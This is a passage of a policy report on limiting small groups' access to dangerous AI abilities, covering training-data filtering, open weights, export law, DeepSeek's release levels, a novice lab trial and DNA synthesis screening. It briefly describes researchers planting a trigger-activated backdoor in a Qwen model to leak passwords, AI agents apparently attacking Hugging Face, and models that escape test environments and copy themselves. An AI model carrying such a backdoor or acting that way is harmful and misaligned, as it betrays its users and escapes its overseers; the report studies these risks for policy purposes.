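The results may not carry over to much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a model trained on a lot of ordinary biology might infer some of what the filter removed. In a separate 2025 experiment, Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. On a test of harmful knowledge, this cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger effect, though the models and tests differed.

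Filtering has also shown weaknesses in AI models trained on genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen. But it was still poor at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuning therefore restored only part of what the filter had kept out.

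Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out than biological knowledge, because it overlaps with the programming skills that customers want. Some Chinese developers are trying to reduce it anyway. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut back the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving material on offensive hacking out of training balances cost and effectiveness well, but is "not perfect". A filter might fail when a model is trained by distillation, since Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities through exchanges that hardly mention them.

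### What defenders gain from open weights

Published weights help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate an attack on its systems in July 2026. OpenAI later traced the attack to AI agents it had been testing.

People investigating a computer break-in may need to give a model the attacker's code, along with records that contain passwords and customers' data. A closed service might block the code because it looks like part of an attack, and using the service means sending confidential data to another company. An open model on the victim's own machines avoids both problems. Its developer also can't withdraw it halfway through the investigation.

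A closed developer can offer defenders some of the same help by loosening restrictions for selected organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. But small hospitals and schools are unlikely to be selected, and recent attackers targeted health and educational organisations. A cheap open model could help these organisations even if it is less capable than the best models, since the attackers mostly exploited well-known weaknesses. Many small organisations would still lack the staff to install the repairs.

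A developer can also use its model to help defenders before it publishes the weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3's weights in August. This helps only the organisations that hear about the flaws and fix them in time.

Defenders who use open models take on some risks that a provider would otherwise handle. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models, which made it leak a project's passwords and keys when given a particular trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a model's cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. Criminals who want a model without refusals can't rely on that signature, because someone has altered the file to remove them, so they have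 to trust whoever did it.

The wider economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and that open-source software eventually adds about 2.2% to national output. They acknowledge little evidence on open-weight AI itself, so these figures mainly show that openness has been valuable in other fields.

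The argument that published weights help defenders is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. A company can use a model's hacking ability to find and fix flaws in its own software, but hardly anyone needs a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The few scientists who do could apply for supervised access to a closed model. Developers can therefore leave such knowledge out of published weights with little harm to defenders, whereas removing hacking ability would also take a useful tool from the hospitals and schools that attackers target.

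## Legal and voluntary limits on publishing weights

A small group can download a capable model only if its developer decides to publish the weights. That decision looks like a much better chokepoint than the millions of downloads that follow, because only a few dozen organisations work at the frontier, and all of them have offices, staff and data centres that a government can find. However, these organisations answer to different governments, and a single release by any of them makes the weights available to everyone.

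### American export law

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Just Security notes that it explicitly targeted only closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

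The exemption for open models follows a general principle of American export law, which does not control most information that anyone can freely obtain and share. Under the 2025 rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a laboratory in China, but not to post them online. This approach makes some sense if the aim is to stop a rival state from obtaining closed models, but it does not restrict downloading published weights, the route that suits small groups best.

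On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The department was worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Until then, American export controls on AI had applied to chips but never to a model itself, according to Lawfare. The department later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

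A government can evidently shut down a closed model very quickly. But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it would have cut off a Canadian hospital but not an American gang.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. To affect small groups, a control must apply before publication. A government can deny chips to a company that would publish a dangerous model, or try to stop it from distilling a closed one. It could also require a licence to publish, which would mean ending the exemption for the most capable models. After publication, a government could bar American companies from hosting the model, but customers could then use a foreign host or run their own copies.

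Just Security opposes export controls on open models and predicts that they would be porous. It recommends assessing the risk of each model and choosing a suitable way to release it, rather than trying to keep public information from particular people. This is a good objection to a list of forbidden countries but a weaker one to a licence for publishing, which would depend on what the model can do and could be a way of following that advice.

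### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control the spread of software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions, so exporting one required a licence. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether he had broken the export rules. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people around the world were using PGP.

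The rules didn't stop people from exporting books. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised and its source code. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 1999. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, so the ruling set no binding precedent. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code online if they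 told the government where it was.

Bernstein's lawsuit was only part of the reason. American software companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed good encryption.

Weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, and foreign developers can supply them too, but a leading AI model costs far more to create. One programmer could write PGP, and anyone who understood the published mathematics could write something similar, so the government faced thousands of possible publishers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If every organisation that could afford to train one withheld its weights, no hobbyist could produce a substitute.

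This advantage lasts only until someone publishes the weights. Lawfare reports that two days after the order to Anthropic, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Many city governments could adapt and republish such a model, though very few could train one from scratch. The advantage also shrinks as training becomes cheaper. A control on publishing weights could therefore work for longer than the encryption controls did and still fail for much the same reason.

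### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In Bernstein's case the appeals court relied on the fact that people read source code. People don't read weights, which would mean nothing to them. Kimi K3's weights would fill more than 900 million pages if printed at one character per parameter and 3,000 characters a page.

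*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that there is no such right because humans use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights concerns what they do, not what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it.

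Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models are pure speech because they model expressive activity. If judges agreed, the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason for a restriction and had made it as narrow as possible. A ban on all open-weight models would probably fail that test, but a rule limited to models that had shown a serious ability to help with biological weapons would have a much better chance.

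In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Courts have developed such protections for other licences. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision, quick review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected.

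Quick decisions would matter a great deal to developers. Open models have recently caught up with closed ones in four to ten months, so if a company waited a year for permission, its model might be out of date. The burden of proof is a bigger problem for safety. The tests that led several companies to add biological safeguards in 2025 were inconclusive, so a government that had to prove the danger might lose its case on the same evidence.

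Research papers are clearly speech even if weights are not, so the methods for building models would keep spreading despite a legal limit on publishing weights. A company that withholds its own weights raises no First Amendment problem, because the amendment restricts only the government.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3's performance alarmed some American officials in July 2026. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, possibly by sanctioning Chinese companies accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that 77 organisations signed a letter on 24 July defending open weights.

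The letter's signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged policymakers not to impose broad limits. They argued that open weights improve access, competition and customers' control over the AI they use, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

Three days after the letter, Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He also thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not apply to the people likely to misuse them, since criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition.

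Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims about safety. He said the letter claimed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

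Amodei wants any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that testing could show a particular open model to be too dangerous, but he doesn't want the government to decide in advance that open models in general are.

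Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models. Their signatures are therefore harder to explain by direct self-interest, though signing spared them the criticism Anthropic received.

Neither side wants to ban open weights as a category, but they disagree about what to assume when nobody knows whether a model would help attackers more than defenders. Amodei has the better case on biological weapons, and the letter has the better case on hacking, because defenders have far more use for a downloadable model that can hack than for one that can help make biological weapons. Mandatory testing would still need a rule for inconclusive results. A closed developer can respond to doubt by adding safeguards and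 monitoring its users, but an open developer has to decide whether to publish the weights before it knows whom they would help more.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

### China's draft export rules

Chinese developers provide nearly all current open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The Chinese government therefore has more direct influence than the US government over what a small group can download.

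On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export limits on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exports of AI systems that are very good at producing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping closed test environments and copying themselves. The Ministry of Commerce told journalists that such technology could endanger national and common security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. Unlike the American chip controls, the draft was written partly with small groups in mind.

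The draft would also require licences to export the weights and core technology of a frontier model that meets any one of these criteria:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that experts thought had reached the first threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the second, but a developer could stay just below that limit by giving a model fewer parameters. Companies also had a reason to publish before the rule took effect, because the draft exempts technology that is already public.

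The licence might not prevent many releases. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, so a company could release a model almost as soon as it reported its plan to do so. A temporary registration requirement took effect immediately, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, according to state media cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. So far this resembles the American rule on encryption code after 2000, which required only a notice. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off open models, though it is not doing so now.

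The proposed ban on attack tools could do more against small groups, depending on how officials apply it to general models that are also good at hacking. If they read it narrowly, it would cover only specialised tools and not the models used in most of the known attacks. The ministry also says that selling access to a restricted model through an online service would not count as exporting it. A foreign hacker could therefore keep using a Chinese company's service, although the company could ban the account.

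Some companies have already changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. They link the draft to this decision and to the cuts Tencent and Moonshot made to their models' hacking abilities. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since it had kept a top model closed earlier in 2026, which Transpacifica attributes to company strategy. A company that withholds weights to make money could publish them again if the market changed.

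### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

DeepSeek's models have been popular with hackers, so its policy of 3 December 2026 may matter more to small groups than the other companies' changes. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will assess each new model separately in each area and assign it one of three levels, which Inc. Russia (2026) describes:

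| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, but below the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

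If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin at L3, it may delay the release, replace the model with another version or limit some of its abilities. Permission to offer a model online does not include permission to publish its weights. DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for publication with the service's protections turned off, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). This is sensible because downloaded copies don't include those protections.

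All three levels compare a model with its competitors, so the policy sets a frontier target. If only the best closed models could give a novice serious help with a pathogen, a DeepSeek model with the same ability would be at L3. Two years later, an equally capable model might be at L1 because other companies had published better ones, though the pathogen would be just as dangerous. This has some logic, since releasing another model adds little risk if anyone can already download one with the same ability. But every L2 release that beats the best open model raises the standard against which DeepSeek and its competitors judge their next release.

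The strictest level may also rarely apply to hacking. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by five months or more, which would put a similar model at L1 or L2.

DeepSeek makes these decisions itself and documents the safety margin internally. It says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to the same article. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether DeepSeek was following its policy, which the company can change at any time.

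### One publisher outside an agreement

Small groups get an ability as soon as the first capable developer publishes it:

date of access = earliest publication date among all developers

Suppose four companies could publish models with the same dangerous ability, the first in May, the second in June, the third in July and the fourth the following March. If only the first company holds back, it delays access by one month. If the first three hold back, they delay it by ten. If the first company publishes in May, the other three achieve nothing by holding back.

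A company that withholds weights on its own loses users and reputation in exchange for a short delay, so it has little reason to do so unless its competitors join in. The companies may also disagree in good faith about the danger. If three of them think a model is too risky to release and the fourth thinks it is harmless, the fourth can still publish comparable weights for anyone to download.

An agreement can be useful without including every AI company. It delays access until the best company outside it catches up, so an agreement among all the leading American and Chinese developers could delay access much longer than one among American companies alone. The remaining companies would have less computing power, and chip controls might slow them further. But as training became cheaper, more of them could reach the same ability, and the agreement would need more members to keep working.

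Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic is a limited example. Z.ai must have prepared the model before it knew about the order, although Lawfare describes the release as the market's reply. GLM-5.2 was also worse at hacking than the best closed models, so it didn't fully replace what Anthropic had switched off. But it gave anyone who had lost access a capable model that the Commerce Department couldn't withdraw.

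By October 2026, the United States and China were making progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, KSL reports. Such a system could warn one government about a dangerous model from the other country, but it would not require either government to stop a company from publishing its model's weights.

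## Biological materials as a later point of control

Export rules, security standards and agreements between developers may all fail to keep a capable model from a small group. A group that wants a biological weapon would still have to do laboratory work, which the model can't do by itself, and obtain biological material, which a supplier can refuse to sell.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

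*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps untrained people with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

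Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus. Three of them formed the core sequence of steps: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The researchers set the goals, and participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate. Active Site, which ran the trial, also notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can change such a result.

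The observed success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. It is strong evidence only against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, for novices using those models.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

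To get more out of the data, they then combined the results of all five tasks. This analysis suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that it helps at all. They chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, so this is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to measure. The same analysis estimates that AI makes success at the core sequence 1.3 times as likely, compared with the 2.7 that multiplying 1.4 across three steps would give, so the per-task figure should not be compounded over the steps of a project.

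The people with AI did get further before they stopped. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A real group wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks, so partial progress may matter more outside the trial.

The internet-only group's result is less reassuring than the comparison between the groups. Without any AI, about one novice in fifteen completed the core sequence, and more than half grew the cells, which experts had expected to depend on teaching by an experienced person. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills.

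Inexperience is a poor safeguard to depend on, but the trial made the work easier than it would be for a small group. It supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the successful participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project by themselves. A terrorist cell would have to do both without attracting attention.

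Written tests show a much larger effect, such as the fourfold gain in accuracy in the trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and others. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. o3 was among the models available in the laboratory trial, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching somebody do a procedure may teach more than reading about it. A smaller laboratory trial by Anthropic in 2025 also found no evidence of uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), but it had only eight participants.

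### Whether newer models would help more

The effect may have been small because the participants lacked practical skill, which a better model might not fix, or because the models gave bad advice, which a better model would fix. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tried to distinguish between these explanations by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

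The reanalysis focused on the DNA assembly task, which starts with choosing materials and a method, a step that needs no practical skill. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, but by the new count only 29 used an approach that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several extra items and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 succeeded, the higher count made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

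Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That figure is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

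They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect a new trial could find more uplift. This is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit. However, their finding is about the models' advice, and no comparable trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Newer models have had mixed results in tests without human participants. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) measures how well models design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was to accept an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* covers how models interpret raw data from routine experiments. It reports improvements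 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but also that the models still fall short on some tasks.

Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. These scientists already have the practical skills that novices lack, so the experiments themselves may slow them down, since experiments take time however good the advice is.

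### How DNA screening works

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies by sending a sequence as a text file, and they receive the molecule by post. This is useful for medicine and agriculture, but somebody could also order genetic material from a dangerous organism. Screening is meant to stop such an order before the company fills it.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how a company that makes synthetic DNA screens its orders. The company first checks the order, usually by comparing the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it checks who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. It then decides whether to make the order. Under the newest American rules, it must also keep a record, which investigators could use if something went wrong.

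Companies need to check both the ordered sequence and the customer's identity. A hospital laboratory that develops vaccines may have a good reason to order a sequence from a dangerous virus, so a match alone doesn't prove bad intent. An identity check alone would give a company as little useful information as it gives a cloud provider. With both checks, the company can question a small number of customers about a specific purchase. Screening has had gaps, including for sequences designed with AI, and developers have fixed some of them.

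Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists first made a virus from chemically synthesised genetic material. Private developers produced screening software for DNA companies in the mid-2000s, and many companies later joined an industry consortium that shared a screening procedure. In April 2024 the White House made screening by suppliers a condition of federal research funding in the life sciences, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A year later, President Trump ordered the government to revise or replace that framework.

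Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. He wants a law, which would benefit his company by making its competitors bear the same costs, but others want one too. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, along with leaders of American DNA companies. The AI companies also have an interest, since a control on DNA costs them nothing and doesn't restrict their models.

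### The American rules of November 2026

The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has verified
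- verify its customers' identity
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run mock attacks on the screening systems, so the government no longer has to rely on suppliers' claims that their screening works. The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. A researcher who breaks them can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

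The policy applies to people who receive federal funding, which most terrorists do not. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The policy would cover an attacker like the radicalised graduate researcher in Zhang's example if their university laboratory had federal funding. It would affect an attacker outside federally funded research only if suppliers chose to screen all their customers rather than run two separate systems. NTI thinks that companies with both federally and privately funded customers may do so, but that those with only privately funded customers have little reason to.

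*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers the views of experts interviewed by the journal Science, who welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen everyone, but found some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and that synthetic DNA is not the only source of danger. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

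What counts as dangerous is also unsettled. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote in October that companies would soon have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The government had not yet published its promised guidance on how to do this. A rule based on function makes sense in principle, but predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than checking it against a list.

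Congress could remove the largest gap by covering every supplier. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. A similar bill is before the House. A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which a later president could revise.

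### Other countries and benchtop machines

DNA is easy to post, so buyers can order it from suppliers in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American screening effort with those in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules may spread through trade, because a foreign company that wants American customers will have to screen. That incentive is weaker for a company that sells only in its own region.

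In May 2026, more than 120 experts, politicians and members of the public asked Australia's agriculture minister to block imports of synthetic DNA from suppliers that don't screen. Australian import permits did not require screening, although several of the largest international suppliers already did it voluntarily, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026). Inspecting parcels at the border is a poor substitute for screening by the supplier. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

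*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of the funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random would have a 72% chance of catching it. That leaves a considerable gap, though a buyer who was caught might face the police as well as a refusal. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, which limits how much anyone should publish about the weaknesses.

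Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company reviews each order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NTI explains that the new policy also requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, and lets it work offline only under limited conditions that NIST has verified. But Gronvall notes that the requirement applies to new machines, while many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines but doesn't require it.

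Screening the sequences sent to a DNA synthesiser resembles the operating licences that Congressman Foster plans to propose for AI chips, but it should be easier to make useful. A synthesiser has to receive the sequence before it can make the DNA, so a screener can examine exactly what the user wants to make, whereas a chip does the same arithmetic whatever its owner is working on.

### DNA orders and compute

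| | DNA orders | Compute for running a model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for harm | Small, but the content matters more than the amount | Very little for advice, much more for thousands of agents |
| What the seller sees | The sequence itself, and the customer | The customer, payment, number of chips and hours of use |
| Burden on lawful users | Some cost and delay, mostly for the few with worrying orders | Identity checks for everyone, and a serious loss of privacy if the seller reads their data |

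A regulator can't identify a small group by how much DNA it orders, so a limit on the quantity a person may buy wouldn't be useful. Counting chips also fails to catch someone who wants advice from a model. DNA is easier to control because the order describes the product, so the seller can look for particular sequences in an order of any size. A cloud company would have to read its customers' private data to learn anything similar. Screening DNA orders is also more informative than checking buyers of explosives precursors, who only have to give a plausible purpose.

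That keeps the burden on lawful users fairly low. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and each flagged order takes two hours to review. Review would take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time reviewer's work. The other 99,000 orders would go ahead with only a routine identity check. If the software flagged 10%, the supplier would need about ten reviewers, and many innocent researchers would wait longer for their materials, so accurate software matters to customers as well as to security.

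One careless supplier also does less damage than one developer who publishes a dangerous model. The supplier sells to one buyer at a time, and the authorities can stop it, but they can't recall published weights. DNA screening can therefore help even if some suppliers don't do it, although a buyer who found one of those suppliers could still avoid screening.

Screening works no matter which model a group has or how the group obtained it, and it also applies to people who don't use AI. It is therefore one of the few controls that could make a biological attack harder than it was before AI. It can't replace other controls, because it covers only synthetic DNA and a trained biologist may have access to other materials.

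A cyberattack requires no material that a supplier could refuse to sell, so once a group has a capable model, the victim's own security is almost the only thing that can still stop the attack.

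## Permanent denial or time to prepare

If only the victim's own security can stop a cyberattack, controls on chips and weights could aim to keep capable models from small groups either indefinitely or just long enough for potential victims to improve their defences. The second aim is easier to achieve, but it helps only if people use the time to make those improvements.

### Treating chips like uranium

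The best-known case for denial is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argue that states can deter each other with threats, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would verify the disposal of obsolete ones. The chips could also check their own location and shut down if smuggled.

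Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and dishonest employees. They don't ask for protection against the most capable states, because that level of security could take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They think that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use biological weapons. They propose an international agreement not to publish models as capable as expert virologists. They also recommend safeguards against misuse for models offered through a service, with exceptions for scientists who prove their identity and their need.

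The case for denial depends on Hendrycks and colleagues' view that attackers have the advantage. A virus can spread while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Software in power grids and water systems can go without repairs for years or decades, because the equipment has to keep running or the company that wrote the software has closed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated programs such as Chrome are easier to defend.

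### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied to them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she thinks a serious attempt at lasting denial would fail and greatly damage people's freedom.

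Her main reason is the difference between what she calls frontier and fixed-capability targets. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark results, and conclude that restricting compute would substantially limit terrorists. Their argument is good for the frontier but weak for a fixed capability, because a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce.

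Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon had fallen in the same way. At first, governments could have watched large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become more invasive and less effective every year.

She would treat the delay before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer can start before any model has the ability, if tests show that it is coming:

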